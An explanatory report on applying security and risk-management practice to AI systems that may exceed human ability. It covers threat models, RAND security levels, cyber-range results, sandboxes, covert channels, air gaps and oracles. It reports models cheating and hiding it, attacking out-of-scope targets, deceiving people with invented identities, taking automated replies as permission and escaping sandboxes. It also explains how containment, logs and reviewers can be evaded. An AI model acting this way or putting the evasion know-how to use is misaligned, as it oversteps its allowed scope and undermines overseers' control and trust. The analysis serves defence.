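# Cyber security and risk management for AI systems that may exceed human capabilities

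## What the two fields do, and what a very capable AI system changes

Information security means protecting information, and the computers that hold it, from anyone who would steal, alter or disable them. Risk management means working out how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and deciding whether to accept the risk, reduce it or give up the activity that causes it. Most large organizations do both. A bank's security staff look for ways to break into the payment system, and its risk managers decide how much to spend on blocking them.

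Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) apply both cyber security and risk management to their own systems. The existing methods need little change to deal with thieves and spies, but they are harder to apply when the danger comes from the AI system itself. People developed these methods to deal with human opponents, weather, wear and honest mistakes, and an AI system may become more capable than the people whose job is to contain it.

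### The vocabulary of information security

The computer security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *information security* in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorized people, programs and devices can read a piece of information. An AI developer's most valuable secret is usually its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who has them can run the model. Integrity means that nobody has changed or destroyed information without authority. Someone who slips false examples into a model's training data violates integrity even if they steal nothing. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. A criminal gang that locks a hospital out of its own records attacks availability. Protecting one property can weaken another. For example, a company that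 completely isolates an AI system to protect its secrets cannot sell access to it.

A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could use. NIST's *vulnerability* entry includes weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as flaws in the system itself, so a help desk that resets passwords for any caller who sounds convincing has a vulnerability. An exploit is a technique that uses a vulnerability to cause a breach. NIST's *attack surface* entry defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out.

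That surface is very large for an AI developer. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, by Ladish and Heim, sketches it for GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. The paper announcing the model had 31 authors. Each developer on such a project has a laptop and needs some access to the models. The code runs on cloud infrastructure with many components, and outside customers reach the finished model through a further interface. The kernel of the Linux operating system, one of these components, contains over 20 million lines of code. A browser plugin on one laptop could steal source code. Ladish and Heim nonetheless regard the human operators as generally the weakest part, because an outsider can trick them into handing over access.

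Attackers differ enormously in what they can do, and Ladish and Heim give an example from each end of the range. At the low end, hackers who were probably teenagers manipulated a few Twitter employees into giving up their credentials in 2020 and took over the accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates. At the high end, the Israeli firm NSO Group sold Pegasus to states for millions of dollars. Pegasus gave its operators full control of a victim's iPhone without the victim clicking on anything.

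Because of this spread, nobody can say how strong a safeguard is without specifying the adversary. Security engineers call this strength the work factor. NICCS's *Explore Terms*, a US government glossary, defines it as the effort or time that an adversary "with specified expertise and resources" would need to overcome a protective measure. The same door lock might have a work factor of two minutes against a locksmith and an afternoon against an untrained teenager. A work factor is useless if it specifies the wrong adversary, even if it was measured carefully.

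### Risk and the ISO 31000 cycle

The most general standard for managing risk, the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". This covers gains as well as losses and leaves the choice of objectives open, so a late product launch can be a risk just as an injury to a bystander can. Product safety engineers use a narrower definition from ISO's Guide 51, in which risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes its sequence of stages from ISO 31000 but gives Guide 51 priority for the content, on the grounds that the main objective with the most advanced AI systems is to protect human life and physical integrity. For the same reason, this report uses "risk" from here on to mean the likelihood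 and severity of harm.

ISO 31000 gives guidance, and organizations cannot get a certificate for following it. ISO confirmed the text in 2023 and has since marked it for revision. The standard's core is a cycle of five stages, illustrated here by a small clinic, with all figures invented.

The clinic keeps $40,000 worth of vaccines in one refrigerator. In the first stage, the manager sets the scope and the criteria. She decides that the exercise covers the refrigerator, its power supply and the staff who check it. She then writes down that the clinic will tolerate an average loss of $2,000 a year in spoiled stock, but no spoiled dose given to a patient. She does this before anyone estimates the risk, because a limit chosen afterwards tends to match the estimate.

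Identification comes next. The staff list what could go wrong, such as a long power cut, a failed compressor or a door left ajar, and what would follow from each. In the analysis they attach a likelihood and a consequence to each item. Local records show a power cut long enough to ruin the stock about once every four years, so the average loss from power cuts alone is

1/4 × $40,000 = $10,000 a year.

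Evaluation compares this figure with the criteria. It is five times the limit, so the clinic has to act or stop storing vaccines. The last stage, treatment, is the action. The clinic buys a standby generator that starts nine times out of ten, which leaves

1/4 × 1/10 × $40,000 = $1,000 a year,

and that leaves room under the limit for the other items on the list. The generator does little for the criterion about patients, however. For that the clinic needs a thermometer that records the temperature through the night, and a rule that staff throw away any dose that has been too warm.

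The manager could also have bought insurance, which transfers risk. NICCS lists transferring, accepting and avoiding a risk alongside controlling it. Ziosi and colleagues leave out transfer and acceptance because neither reduces harm. In the clinic's case, an insurer would replace the money but would not help a patient who had received a useless vaccine.

Alongside these stages, ISO 31000 calls for consultation, continuous monitoring and record-keeping, and it says the organization should repeat the process as it learns. It defines a control as any measure that maintains or modifies risk, and warns that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect", as when a generator has no fuel.

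### Accidents and adversaries

The clinic's manager can multiply one-quarter by one-tenth because power cuts happen at the same rate whether or not the generator is working. But suppose a former employee wants to ruin the vaccines and knows which week the generator is away for repair. If he cuts the power that week, the clinic loses the full $40,000, even though the generator still works nine times in ten.

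Engineers distinguish safety, which deals with accidents, from security, which deals with adversaries who choose the time and place and look for whatever the defender forgot. Past success is weaker evidence in security than in safety. A hundred successful starts are good evidence that a generator will start in the next storm, but a hundred failed burglaries are weaker evidence that the next one will fail, because the next burglar may have studied the lock. Ladish and Heim describe the resulting habit of mind, which the profession calls the security mindset, as thinking about how somebody could make things fail, whereas good engineering involves thinking about how things can work.

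An AI system that gets around its own safeguards does not fit neatly into either AI safety or AI security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, and treats those attacks as external. Under that definition, the AI system is the target. If the system itself defeats a safeguard, its developers would call the event an accident, since none of them intended it. Yet the safeguard has failed as it would against a human attacker, because the system was searching for a way past it.

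This can happen without malice. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, cites research in which AI agents on harmless tasks responded to obstacles by exploiting vulnerabilities, disabling security defences or working out how to move data past the software meant to stop it. (An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line, a browser or other software.) Such a case does not fit well with the NICCS glossary's description of an attacker as a party with malicious intent. For someone designing a safeguard, intent matters less than whether the other side adapts. If it does, the probability calculations used for accidents no longer apply, and the designer needs the methods of security, whatever is going on inside the model.

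### Asset, instrument, attacker

A security analysis can treat an AI system as an asset that somebody wants to steal, a tool that an attacker uses, or a possible attacker that already has inside access.

The asset is the most familiar of these. A state or a rival company that copies the weights gets the result of an expensive training run without paying for it. Ladish and Heim expected states to try, partly for military and commercial reasons and partly because governments may come to see advanced AI as strategically decisive, as they once did nuclear weapons. They cite a campaign from 2011 to 2013 in which Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 American drone companies. A conventional security team would recognize nearly all of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out protection for AI laboratories against attack by nation states. Its stated objectives are the confidentiality,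 integrity and availability of the laboratory's critical assets.

An AI system used as a tool helps a human attacker write a convincing message or find a flaw in software. The attacker becomes faster and perhaps more skilled, but a person or organization with a budget and a purpose is still behind the attack. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how advanced AI affects the security of critical infrastructure, covers adversaries of this kind: opportunists, criminals, political hackers, state-sponsored groups and people with help from an insider. It considers how they might use AI to strengthen an attack, compromise an AI system or tamper with its suppliers.

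What follows is mainly about the AI system as a possible inside attacker. A developer runs the model on its own machines and gives it access to code and internal tools, which it needs to do useful work. *AI Security Priorities* describes two ways the model could then attack the infrastructure that hosts it. Another party, such as a criminal, a foreign intelligence service or another AI system, might direct it to do so. Or, as with the agents on harmless tasks, it might do so in the course of its own work. The possibility is no longer hypothetical, because in 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the environments meant to contain them and attacked outside computers.

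Official definitions have been slow to include AI systems that act as attackers. NIST's *attacker* entry begins with the words "a person", and NICCS defines an insider threat as a person or group of persons within an organization. This is a little odd, because the same NICCS glossary treats programs as active elsewhere. Its definition of a "subject", the active party in a decision about access, includes a process or a device. It also has an entry for the worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, though a worm does what its author wrote it to do. NIST's preliminary draft of cybersecurity guidance for AI, with comments due by January 30, 2026, is organized under three headings, which are securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. These headings cover AI as an asset to protect and as a tool for defence or attack. Some of the work under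 the first heading would also restrain a hostile model, but no heading names that as the aim.

Sources disagree somewhat about how much new work the attacker role calls for. The SL5 standard calls misaligned models, which behave in ways their developers did not intend, "a distinct form of insider threat". It holds that the defences against them overlap substantially with those against nation states, and its current revision contains no measures specific to misaligned models. *AI Security Priorities*, however, argues that agents combine the hard parts of insider and outsider threats, and that they could overpower insider defences that depend on human labour.

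The SL5 position looks right for measures that do not depend on who is trying to get past them, such as a physical limit on how fast data can leave a building, which slows a spy and a model alike. It looks weaker for measures that assume the insider is a person. Ladish and Heim call background checks essential, but these checks work because an employee has a past, a reputation and something to lose, and a model has none of these. However, a developer can pause a model, copy it and test it thousands of times, which no employer can do with its staff.

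The extreme case is a superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains of interest. No such system exists, but current systems exceed most specialists at some tasks while failing at others that look easier. The strength of a safeguard depends on the system's ability at the particular task involved, not on its general ability. For example, if an engineer reads a model's code before it runs, that safeguard weakens once the model can write code whose effects the engineer cannot follow, even if the model is still very bad at running a shop.

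Neither field has to start again because of very capable AI systems. Much of what they know about locks, records, limits and fallible staff stays true whoever the opponent is. But each practice also assumes something about the opponent, and often nobody wrote the assumption down because every opponent had satisfied it for decades. For each practice, we therefore need to ask what it assumes and whether that still holds for a more capable opponent.

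## Describing the attacker when the attacker may be the AI system

Security engineers record their assumptions about an attacker in a threat model, which states what they are protecting, from whom, and what the attacker can do. A complete threat model names each asset and the property that must be protected, for instance that nobody outside the company can read the weights. It also lists the attacker's initial access, knowledge, skill, money and time, and the people and equipment the defender trusts to work correctly.

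A security claim, like a work factor, is meaningful only if it specifies an attacker. It states that a property holds against every attack that attacker could carry out, as long as the trusted parts work. If a second attacker can do everything the first can and more, a claim that holds against the second also holds against the first, but the reverse does not follow.

Suppose, for example, that a system picks passwords at random from a trillion possibilities. An attacker who has to use the login page, which accepts 1,000 guesses a second, needs

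10¹² / 10³ = 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years,

to try them all. Another attacker has copied the file of scrambled passwords and can test ten billion guesses a second on their own machines. That attacker finishes in 100 seconds. The password is equally long in both cases.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is a common starting point for AI developers. RAND, a US research organization, based it partly on interviews with 32 experts. RAND revised the report in June 2024 only to correct formatting, add acknowledgements and extend an appendix, so it predates all the models discussed below.

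RAND sorts attackers into five categories by their resources and skill, and defines a security level (SL) for each. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs. SL2 is meant for professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort, and SL3 for criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state groups, each of which can mount more than 100 such operations a year. SL5 is meant for the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

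The study then lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff, tampering with a supplier's equipment and, at the extreme, military takeover. Experts rated the feasibility of each vector from 1 to 5 for each category of attacker, assuming a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 protection. RAND assigned the defence against each vector to the level of the weakest attacker who scored above 1. Eight vectors were probably out of reach for the three weaker categories but feasible for at least one of the stronger two, so a company needs defences against those eight only if it aims for SL4 or SL5.

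RAND's list of attackers leaves out the model itself. The study covers only theft, copying or mimicry of the weights, and the attackers it describes are people and organizations. A model that sabotages its developer's code or breaks into somebody else's computers has stolen no weights. A company could therefore fully meet SL5 without being able to claim anything about either event, and a reader who takes "SL5" to mean "secure" will miss this. The limited scope is reasonable, since one study cannot cover everything, and RAND does name integrity and misuse as important matters outside it.

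RAND's scale also fits AI models badly. Each category includes all the abilities of the ones below it. That is roughly true of human organizations, since an intelligence agency that can find unknown software flaws can also bribe a clerk. But an AI model may be better than most professionals at finding flaws and have no way to enter a building. It would score high on some of the 38 attack vectors and 1 on others, so a threat model for it needs a separate estimate for each kind of attack.

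By 2026 at least one developer had included its own AI model as a possible attacker in its threat model. When OpenAI explained the safeguards that GPT-6 Astra required, it listed two pathways to severe cyber harm. Malicious people might use the model, or the model might take unauthorized action itself.

### How well current models attack networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the most useful public measurements. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first exploring a corporate network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. AISI reported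 that in May a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved "Cooling Tower", a range no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

These samples are small. If the two versions were equally able, the newer one would still lead by this much or more nearly one time in five by chance. The ranges were also easy targets because the attacker started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

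AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two models had solved it by December 1, when AISI published the results. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as an imitation of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. AISI had planted a route for the attacker to find in its earlier ranges, but it planted none in this one. It told the models only that their goal was to gain administrative control of the research domain.

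Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's result is good evidence of a success rate above about 78%, since a model with a lower rate would succeed in all 12 independent runs less than one time in twenty. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

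Several conditions helped the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards and turned off one standard Windows protection, and no security team was watching the network. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

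Some of the sceptics Epoch AI describes also pointed out that GPT-5.5's release did not lead to a catastrophe, even though the model matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is evidence about harm in the outside world, where released models have safeguards and attackers face defenders. It is weaker evidence about what a model could do inside its developer's network, where it already has an account and may run without those safeguards.

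A developer assessing what a model could do on the developer's own network should therefore base its plans on the Zero Energy result. Threat models also go out of date. Engadget reports that the NCSC now advises organizations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as obsolete.

### How far a model resembles an insider

A model with an account on its developer's network has much in common with an employee, and companies have long experience with dishonest employees. RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, and RAND adds them to its threat model at SL3.

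Access limits designed for people also suit an AI system that may be the attacker. RAND recommends that few people have access to the weights, and that they work through an interface that makes copying difficult. A computer can enforce the same restrictions on a model's account, provided the model cannot find a flaw in the software that enforces them.

Separation of duties requires two people for a sensitive action, so that a thief needs an accomplice. If one employee in a hundred would take part in a theft, and employees decide independently, both members of a random pair would take part one time in 10,000. Two copies of a model share the same weights and will tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so the chance that both would take part could stay close to one in a hundred. For the rule to work with AI systems, the second approval has to come from a person, or at least from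 a model with different training.

Logging also works, but reading the logs is harder. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments a model processes. At RAND's rate of about four tokens to three words, that is 55 million words, which would take one person nearly two years to read full-time. Much of it may be text the model processed repeatedly, but even a tenth would take a reviewer two months.

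Other protections, such as background checks and deterrence, depend on the insider being human. The previous section explained why background checks fail. The chance of prison can deter a clerk from stealing, but nobody knows what penalty would similarly deter a model. Its developer can threaten to shut it down or retrain it, but this deters only a model that acts to avoid shutdown or retraining, and such a model might also resist its developer in other ways.

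An employee is also one person in one place. Colleagues notice absences, door records show who was in the building, and dismissal removes the whole problem. A model can run as hundreds of copies, which changes the arithmetic of rare successes. Suppose each attempt at a theft has a 1% chance of working. An employee who tries three times succeeds with a probability of about 3%. If 300 copies try once each, the probability of at least one success is

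1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

This assumes the attempts are independent, and the figure would be lower if all the copies tried the same thing. But a safeguard that is good enough against a few attempts by one employee may still be inadequate against a model.

### Hazard or adversary

Some writers doubt that "threat" is the right word. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, points out that threat modelling implies a threat actor, and that some risks from AI have no clear one. Chin instead treats a model's capabilities, where relevant, as a hazard (a potential source of harm) and traces how they could lead, step by step, to injury or loss.

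Whether the AI system is treated as a hazard or an adversary affects how far a test result can be relied on. As with the clinic's generator, a measured average rate is a sound basis for designing against a hazard, but a poor guide against an adversary who chooses when to act.

The case for assuming an adversary comes from the security mindset. Bruce Schneier, a security engineer, illustrated it in a 2008 essay with a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering live ants by post. Most buyers saw the card as a way to get ants, but Schneier noticed that it could also be used to send ants to a stranger. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, applied the idea to AI and distinguished between adding a defence for every attack one can imagine and designing a system whose safety depends on few assumptions. For instance, a developer could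 block every website that a model might misuse, or could remove the network connection so that safety doesn't depend on a complete list of websites. The distinction matters more with a very capable system, which may find attacks that its developers did not imagine.

One argument against assuming the worst about an AI model is that its developers train it, so they have some influence over its behavior that they don't have over an outside attacker's. Training might produce a model that looks for ways around its safeguards, but it might also produce one that respects them. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, which is some evidence of progress. A company that treats every action as an attack also gets little work out of its model. And if it assumes the worst about the model's abilities as well as its intent, it can't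 design a useful safeguard, because none works against an attacker that can do anything.

A threat model can assume the worst about the AI system's intentions and still rely on measurements of its capabilities.

### Harm without malice

Even a model with no hostile aim can do what an attacker would do. *Thoughts on Superintelligence Security*, an essay by a software security practitioner, describes a 1997 class project at the University of Texas at Austin in which students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe against each other. One program learned to win by making a move extremely far away on the board, which caused its opponents to run out of memory and crash. In security terms, this was an attack on availability, although the program had no concept of an opponent's computer.

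A more skilled model may break a rule that a less skilled one follows, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model chooses the route with the higher score, where the score is the chance of finishing the task, minus 0.6 if the route breaks a rule. The permitted route works 20% of the time and scores 0.2. A forbidden route works 70% of the time and scores 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so the model takes the permitted route. A more skilled version makes the forbidden route work 95% of the time, which raises its score to 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35, so this version breaks the rule even though the penalty is the same. Skill can also improve the permitted route, so a more capable model may behave better or worse, and only testing can show which.

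Tests suggest that the problem is common. AISI tested models for cheating, which it defines as pursuing a goal through unintended or unauthorized means. Every one attempted to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

AISI studied a more serious form in September 2026. It gave models a simulated security task with a defined scope and recorded whether they attacked anything outside it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. At a rate of 6.3%, ten independent runs have a 48% chance of including at least one attack. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local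 systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked others.

Astra's conduct fits neither category well. It invented identities to deceive software developers, as a human attacker might. But it often asked for permission first, which a determined enemy would have no reason to do. When it got an automated reply with the instruction to use its best judgement, it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

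The test was limited because AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity, and because Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. But a model's belief that it is in a simulation offers little protection, since the belief can be wrong. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

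AISI's result and OpenAI's finding that Astra breaks fewer restrictions than Sol can both be true, because OpenAI described overall conduct, whereas AISI looked at one serious kind of violation with the filters off. A model can break fewer rules in total and still be more likely to break an important one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The AISI figure matters more for a threat model, because a safeguard has to work when the model tries to get past it.

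### One threat model at three levels of ability

Suppose a company runs a research model on its own computing cluster. The model writes code for experiments and runs it in a sandbox, which is meant to keep programs from affecting anything outside it. The model also submits changes to the company's shared code. The company wants to protect the model's weights, the shared code and other people's computers. The model starts with an ordinary account inside the sandbox and no internet connection. The company trusts its hardware and its administrators, and it assumes the worst about the model's goals.

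The table shows what the company can claim at three assumed levels of ability. A novice model can use published attacks but cannot find new flaws. An expert model matches a strong professional team and can find unknown flaws in ordinary software within days. A superior model outperforms the company's staff at every relevant task, including persuasion.

| Claim | What it depends on | Novice | Expert | Superior |
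|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot read the weights file | Permissions in the operating system | Holds if the software is up to date | Lost | Lost |
| The model cannot reach outside computers | Sandbox software and network settings | Holds if the settings are correct | Lost | Lost |
| Reviewers catch harmful changes to the shared code | Staff who understand the code | Holds for careful reviewers | Weakened | Lost |
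| The logs are complete | A separate logging machine | Holds | Doubtful | Lost |
| Copying out all the weights takes at least 231 days | A hardware limit on outgoing data | Holds | Holds | Holds only while nobody removes the limit |

"Lost" means the company no longer has grounds for the claim. The model may never read the weights file, but the company would be relying on the model's conduct instead of the safeguard.

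The first two claims fail against an expert model because both depend on ordinary software having no flaw that the model can find. That assumption already looks unsafe. In tests by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra escaped from a browser's sandbox and separately gained full control of a hardened operating system. The company could make the second claim hold again by physically disconnecting the cluster, but this would rule out some useful work.

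The claim about reviewers fails later, when the staff can no longer follow the model's code. An expert model can hide a harmful change from a tired reviewer, but a careful reviewer still has a chance of catching it.

The 231 days come from arithmetic. If the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out 100 kilobytes a second, the transfer needs

2 × 10¹² / 10⁵ = 2 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 231 days.

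Skill at finding software flaws does not change this. But the claim covers only a full copy. If a version compressed to a quarter of the size works nearly as well, the model needs only 58 days. Against a superior model, the claim also depends on the administrators, because the model might persuade one of them that the limit is slowing important research and should be removed.

To choose a column, the company has to test the model for the specific abilities involved, without the safeguards it adds for customers, and repeat the tests for each new model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy on every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. A company that replaced Sol with Astra might therefore no longer be able to make the first two claims, even if it changed nothing else on the cluster.

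## Isolating a system: sandboxes, air gaps and covert channels

The company in the last example used two forms of isolation, a sandbox to keep its model away from outside computers and a hardware limit to slow any copying of the weights. Computer scientists have studied both ideas since the early 1970s, when they were concerned about programs written by strangers.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could safely run someone else's program on confidential data. Suppose a taxpayer uses a stranger's program to calculate her tax. The program has to read her accounts, so she cannot deny it access, but she needs some way to stop it from passing them to its author. A leak is harder to detect than a wrong calculation because it usually leaves no trace.

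Lampson, a researcher at Xerox, required that a confined program be unable to leak data even if its author wrote it to do so. His standard allows an attempted leak to halt the program. The standard suits an AI system well because it requires no assumption about the program's goals.

Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious, such as saving the accounts in a file that the program's author can open. Others are harder to spot. If the author gets a copy of the bill, the program can encode a few bits (yes-or-no choices) in the amount. It can also make the computer work harder at some moments than at others, and a second program on the same machine can detect the changes in speed. Lampson called this a covert channel, a path that carries information though nobody designed it to. Other programs also affect the computer's speed, so the signal is noisy. But with a suitable code, a message will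 get through reliably unless the effect is exactly zero, although a fainter signal will carry it more slowly.

Later writers divide covert channels into storage channels and timing channels. In a storage channel, one program changes something in the system that another program can check, even if the rules forbid them to communicate. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, written for an early operating system, gives the example of a shared resource that one program fills up and another finds full. In a timing channel, the information lies in when something happens, as Shmatikov explains in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*. Someone allowed to send only blank postcards could still send a message by posting them on agreed days.

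The simplest solution is total isolation, where the confined program may not call any other program. Lampson rejected this as impractical, because a program can hardly read a disk without help from the operating system. He therefore let the confined program use other programs, as long as the customer either confined them too or trusted them. Nobody can confine the operating system, so the customer has to trust it. To close the covert channels, the operating system would make the program's visible behaviour follow a pattern the customer had fixed in advance, for example by slowing the program down. This can take a lot of resources. For customers who could tolerate some leakage, Lampson mentioned a less demanding alternative, which was to limit how much information the covert channels could carry.

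All of this depends on knowing the channels. Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system, and he used his own examples in place of a complete list. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains that a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so fixing bugs does not solve the problem. For example, a shared table can fill up in a correct operating system. A theorem also rules out any general procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary program is safely contained. A list of known channels therefore has the same weakness as the list of blocked websites in the previous section.

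### What each kind of isolation relies on

The trusted computing base is the hardware, software and people that must all work correctly for a security claim to hold. Calling a component "trusted" means that the claim fails if the component fails, whether or not it deserves trust. Stronger isolation generally reduces what a program shares with the outside world, so less has to be trusted.

| Isolation | How it separates the program | What must work correctly |
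|---|---|---|
| Process | The operating system gives the program its own memory and limits what it may open | The kernel (the core of the operating system), the permission settings and the processor |
| Container | The program also gets its own view of files and network, but shares the kernel with other programs | The kernel, and the software that sets up the container |
| Virtual machine | The program gets a simulated computer with its own operating system | The software that runs the simulated computer, and the hardware it shares with others |
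| Separate hardware | The program has a physical computer to itself, still on a network | The network equipment, its settings and every service the computer can reach |
| Air gap | The computer has no connection to outside networks | The building, the people, and whatever they carry in and out |

A process and a container both depend on the whole kernel. A sandbox can switch off functions that the program does not need, which reduces the number of flaws within its reach. A virtual machine has even fewer points of attack, but its software has flaws too. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) searched a public database of known flaws and found that every major sandboxing and virtual machine product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. The rate of discovery suggested that many more remained. They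 also warned that programs using graphics processors, which AI developers depend on, are harder to isolate because the driver software is complicated and needs low-level access to the hardware.

In 2017 this was a worry about future systems. OpenAI has since tested GPT-6 Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The test measured how well the model could build attacks from known flaws, but Astra also found and used two previously unknown ones. The claims that processes, containers and virtual machines can isolate a system all assume that the software has no such flaws. Formal verification has proved this for only a few small pieces of software.

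Separate hardware removes any leak that depends on sharing a processor or memory. Data can still leak over the network, and every service that the isolated computer can contact becomes part of the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* notes that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a protected area of the computer's main processor, so the main processor belongs to that base too. The draft standard also warns that current chips cannot stop someone from combining several permitted operations into a leak.

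Of the ways to isolate a system, an air gap depends least on software. Skill at finding software flaws does not create a physical connection, so air gaps carry over to more capable systems with little change. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) points out two remaining weaknesses. Developers may make unplanned connections to get around a technical problem, and a computer gives off radio signals that vary with what it is calculating. The SL5 draft addresses the second weakness with shielding and a ban on wireless devices, cameras and microphones in the protected rooms. It allows the air-gapped network to span several buildings, joined by links that pass through encryption devices from two different suppliers. Whether anyone can secure long links like these against a leading state is listed in the draft as an open question. Because an "air-gapped" system can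 be much larger than a computer in a locked room, a buyer or regulator should ask where its boundary lies.

### Tests whose results a developer can believe

Lampson's customer only wanted to keep her accounts private. A developer who isolates an AI system usually wants to test it as well, and has to know that the test results are real. Babcock and colleagues were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability at most mental tasks. They set out six requirements for a system that contains one:

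- It blocks unintended inputs and outputs.
- Logs and debugging tools show the computation that actually took place.
- Automatic checks, or tripwires, halt the AI system if it misbehaves, and it can neither remove them nor inspect them in detail.
- A developer can repeat any test exactly.
- Staff can return the hardware to a clean state after each test.
- Tests that run at the same time cannot exchange information.

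An air gap helps with the first requirement and does almost nothing for the others. Suppose a developer runs a disconnected model for a month and the log shows no attempt to break the rules. If the model could edit the log, the log would look the same whether the model had behaved well or had successfully tampered with it. The developer might then trust the log and connect the model to the internet, in which case the air gap would only have delayed the harm.

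The requirement to repeat tests is harder to meet than it sounds because language models in normal use do not reliably give identical outputs for identical inputs, as Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) note in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. Small differences in rounding, hardware and how the system groups requests can change the result. A developer who reruns a suspicious test may therefore see different behaviour even though nobody has tampered with anything.

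If an AI system is dangerous, testing it to find that out may be dangerous too, as Babcock and colleagues acknowledge. They give the example of a system trained to get the highest possible score in Super Mario. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code. A capable system could find the same bugs, then look for flaws in the computer that runs the game, since exploiting them might raise its score further. The developer would learn how capable the system was only after it had left the game. This is a reason to set the strength of isolation by what the next model might be able to do.

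### Oracles

Some designs also restrict what the AI system can tell people. One is the oracle, a confined AI system that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed oracles at length, and *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* is a shorter companion to their work. One argument for oracles is that people with opposed politics could agree that a safe one stays confined and answers accurately, whereas they would not agree on what values to give an AI system that acts by itself.

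The main weakness in isolating an AI system is the person who reads its output. Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI system in five conversations with volunteers, who would each receive $10 for refusing to let him out. He persuaded three of them to release him. This is weak evidence about trained staff, since the sample was tiny and the volunteers knew that nothing real would escape. But Yudkowsky had only human powers of persuasion. An oracle could also do harm without asking for release, for example by supplying a useful design with a hidden defect, or people could come to rely on it so heavily that nobody dared to turn it off.

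One remedy is to allow only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Ten such answers have

3¹⁰ = 59,049

possible combinations, which is far too few to spell out a persuasive argument or a piece of software. Resetting the oracle after each answer helps too, because it blocks plans that depend on remembering earlier ones. Lampson had the same rule for confined programs. These limits work by counting, so they hold against an oracle of any ability. However, they do not make an answer true. If a company asks whether a drug is safe and acts on a false "yes", one bit has done the damage.

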